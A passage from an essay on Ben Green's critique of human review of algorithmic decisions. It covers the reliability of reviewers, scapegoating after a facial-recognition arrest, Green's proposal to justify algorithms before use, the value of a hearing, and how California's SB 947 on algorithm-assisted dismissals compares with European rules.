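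Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Companies and agencies can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Even meaningful review relies on measures that may not help, such as explanations, which can make people more likely to trust a wrong recommendation.

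An organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find its errors. This is difficult, and Sele and Chugunova's participants missed many of the worst recommendations. Reviewers can do better when they have information the algorithm lacks, and Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline overrode many of their tool's errors. The evidence supports Green's view that lawmakers should not assume review works, but it doesn't show that review always fails.

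Some official guidance could encourage reviewers to override correct decisions. Green points to European and British guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. Suppose a system is right in 98 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 98 times, and so might one who approved nearly everything without checking. A company worried about its agreement rate could tell reviewers to disagree more often, which would make its decisions worse even though they appeared better supervised.

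Green also objects that reviewers can take the blame for decisions made higher up. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but mainly blames the people who chose to use such a system.

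Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable, that it suits the decision, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. Researchers would test the oversight in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

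The amount of human involvement would depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, as with routine supermarket orders, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, people should make it by default, even if the algorithm is reliable, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. Many dismissals would belong in this group.

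Green wrote about governments, and some of the proposal is hard to transfer to companies because voters don't approve a retailer's software. A regulator or a union could fill part of that role, and SB 947 already lets a union waive the law in an agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management. Companies could adopt the testing requirement more easily, but they would also have to keep monitoring the system after introducing it, as Green proposes for agencies, because a short test can miss rare failures.

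### Review as a hearing

One reply to Green is that human review has purposes other than accuracy. Researchers usually compare a decision with an outcome, such as a pupil's rank or a defendant's rearrest. They don't measure whether the person affected had a chance to answer, or whether anyone took responsibility.

An appeal can bring in facts no reviewer would have found alone. The driver the camera penalised can explain that another car cut him off and ask someone to watch the video.

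People may also want a hearing even if it is unlikely to change the decision. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and the philosopher Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Suppose a company reviews 100 dismissals and reverses one. The other 99 people may still value having been able to explain themselves to somebody who could have changed the result, even if the reviews seem hardly worth the time when judged on accuracy alone.

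Another reason for review is that it makes someone responsible for the decision. If a manager has to sign a dismissal and give reasons, the employee knows whose decision to challenge, and a court can question that manager. A company can't meet this duty by pointing to a score. But the manager needs real authority over the decision, or she will become the kind of scapegoat Green describes.

This reply doesn't justify every kind of review. A supervisor who approves a dismissal without speaking to the worker gives him no hearing, even if she reads the file carefully. The reply also does little to justify reviewing stock orders, where there is nobody to hear. And it barely weakens Green's demand for testing, because a fair hearing after an unjustified dismissal is a poor substitute for software that doesn't recommend unjustified dismissals.

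By this standard, SB 947 requires less than the European rules. An employer that relied primarily on software must tell a dismissed employee so in writing, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact for more information. But the law gives the employee no right to speak to the reviewer before the decision or to have anyone reconsider the decision afterwards. Article 22 includes a right to contest the decision when a company relies on the contract or consent exception, and the Platform Work Directive gives app workers a right to a review. The appeal Amazon described in 2019 would also have given a dismissed worker more of a hearing than California's law will require.
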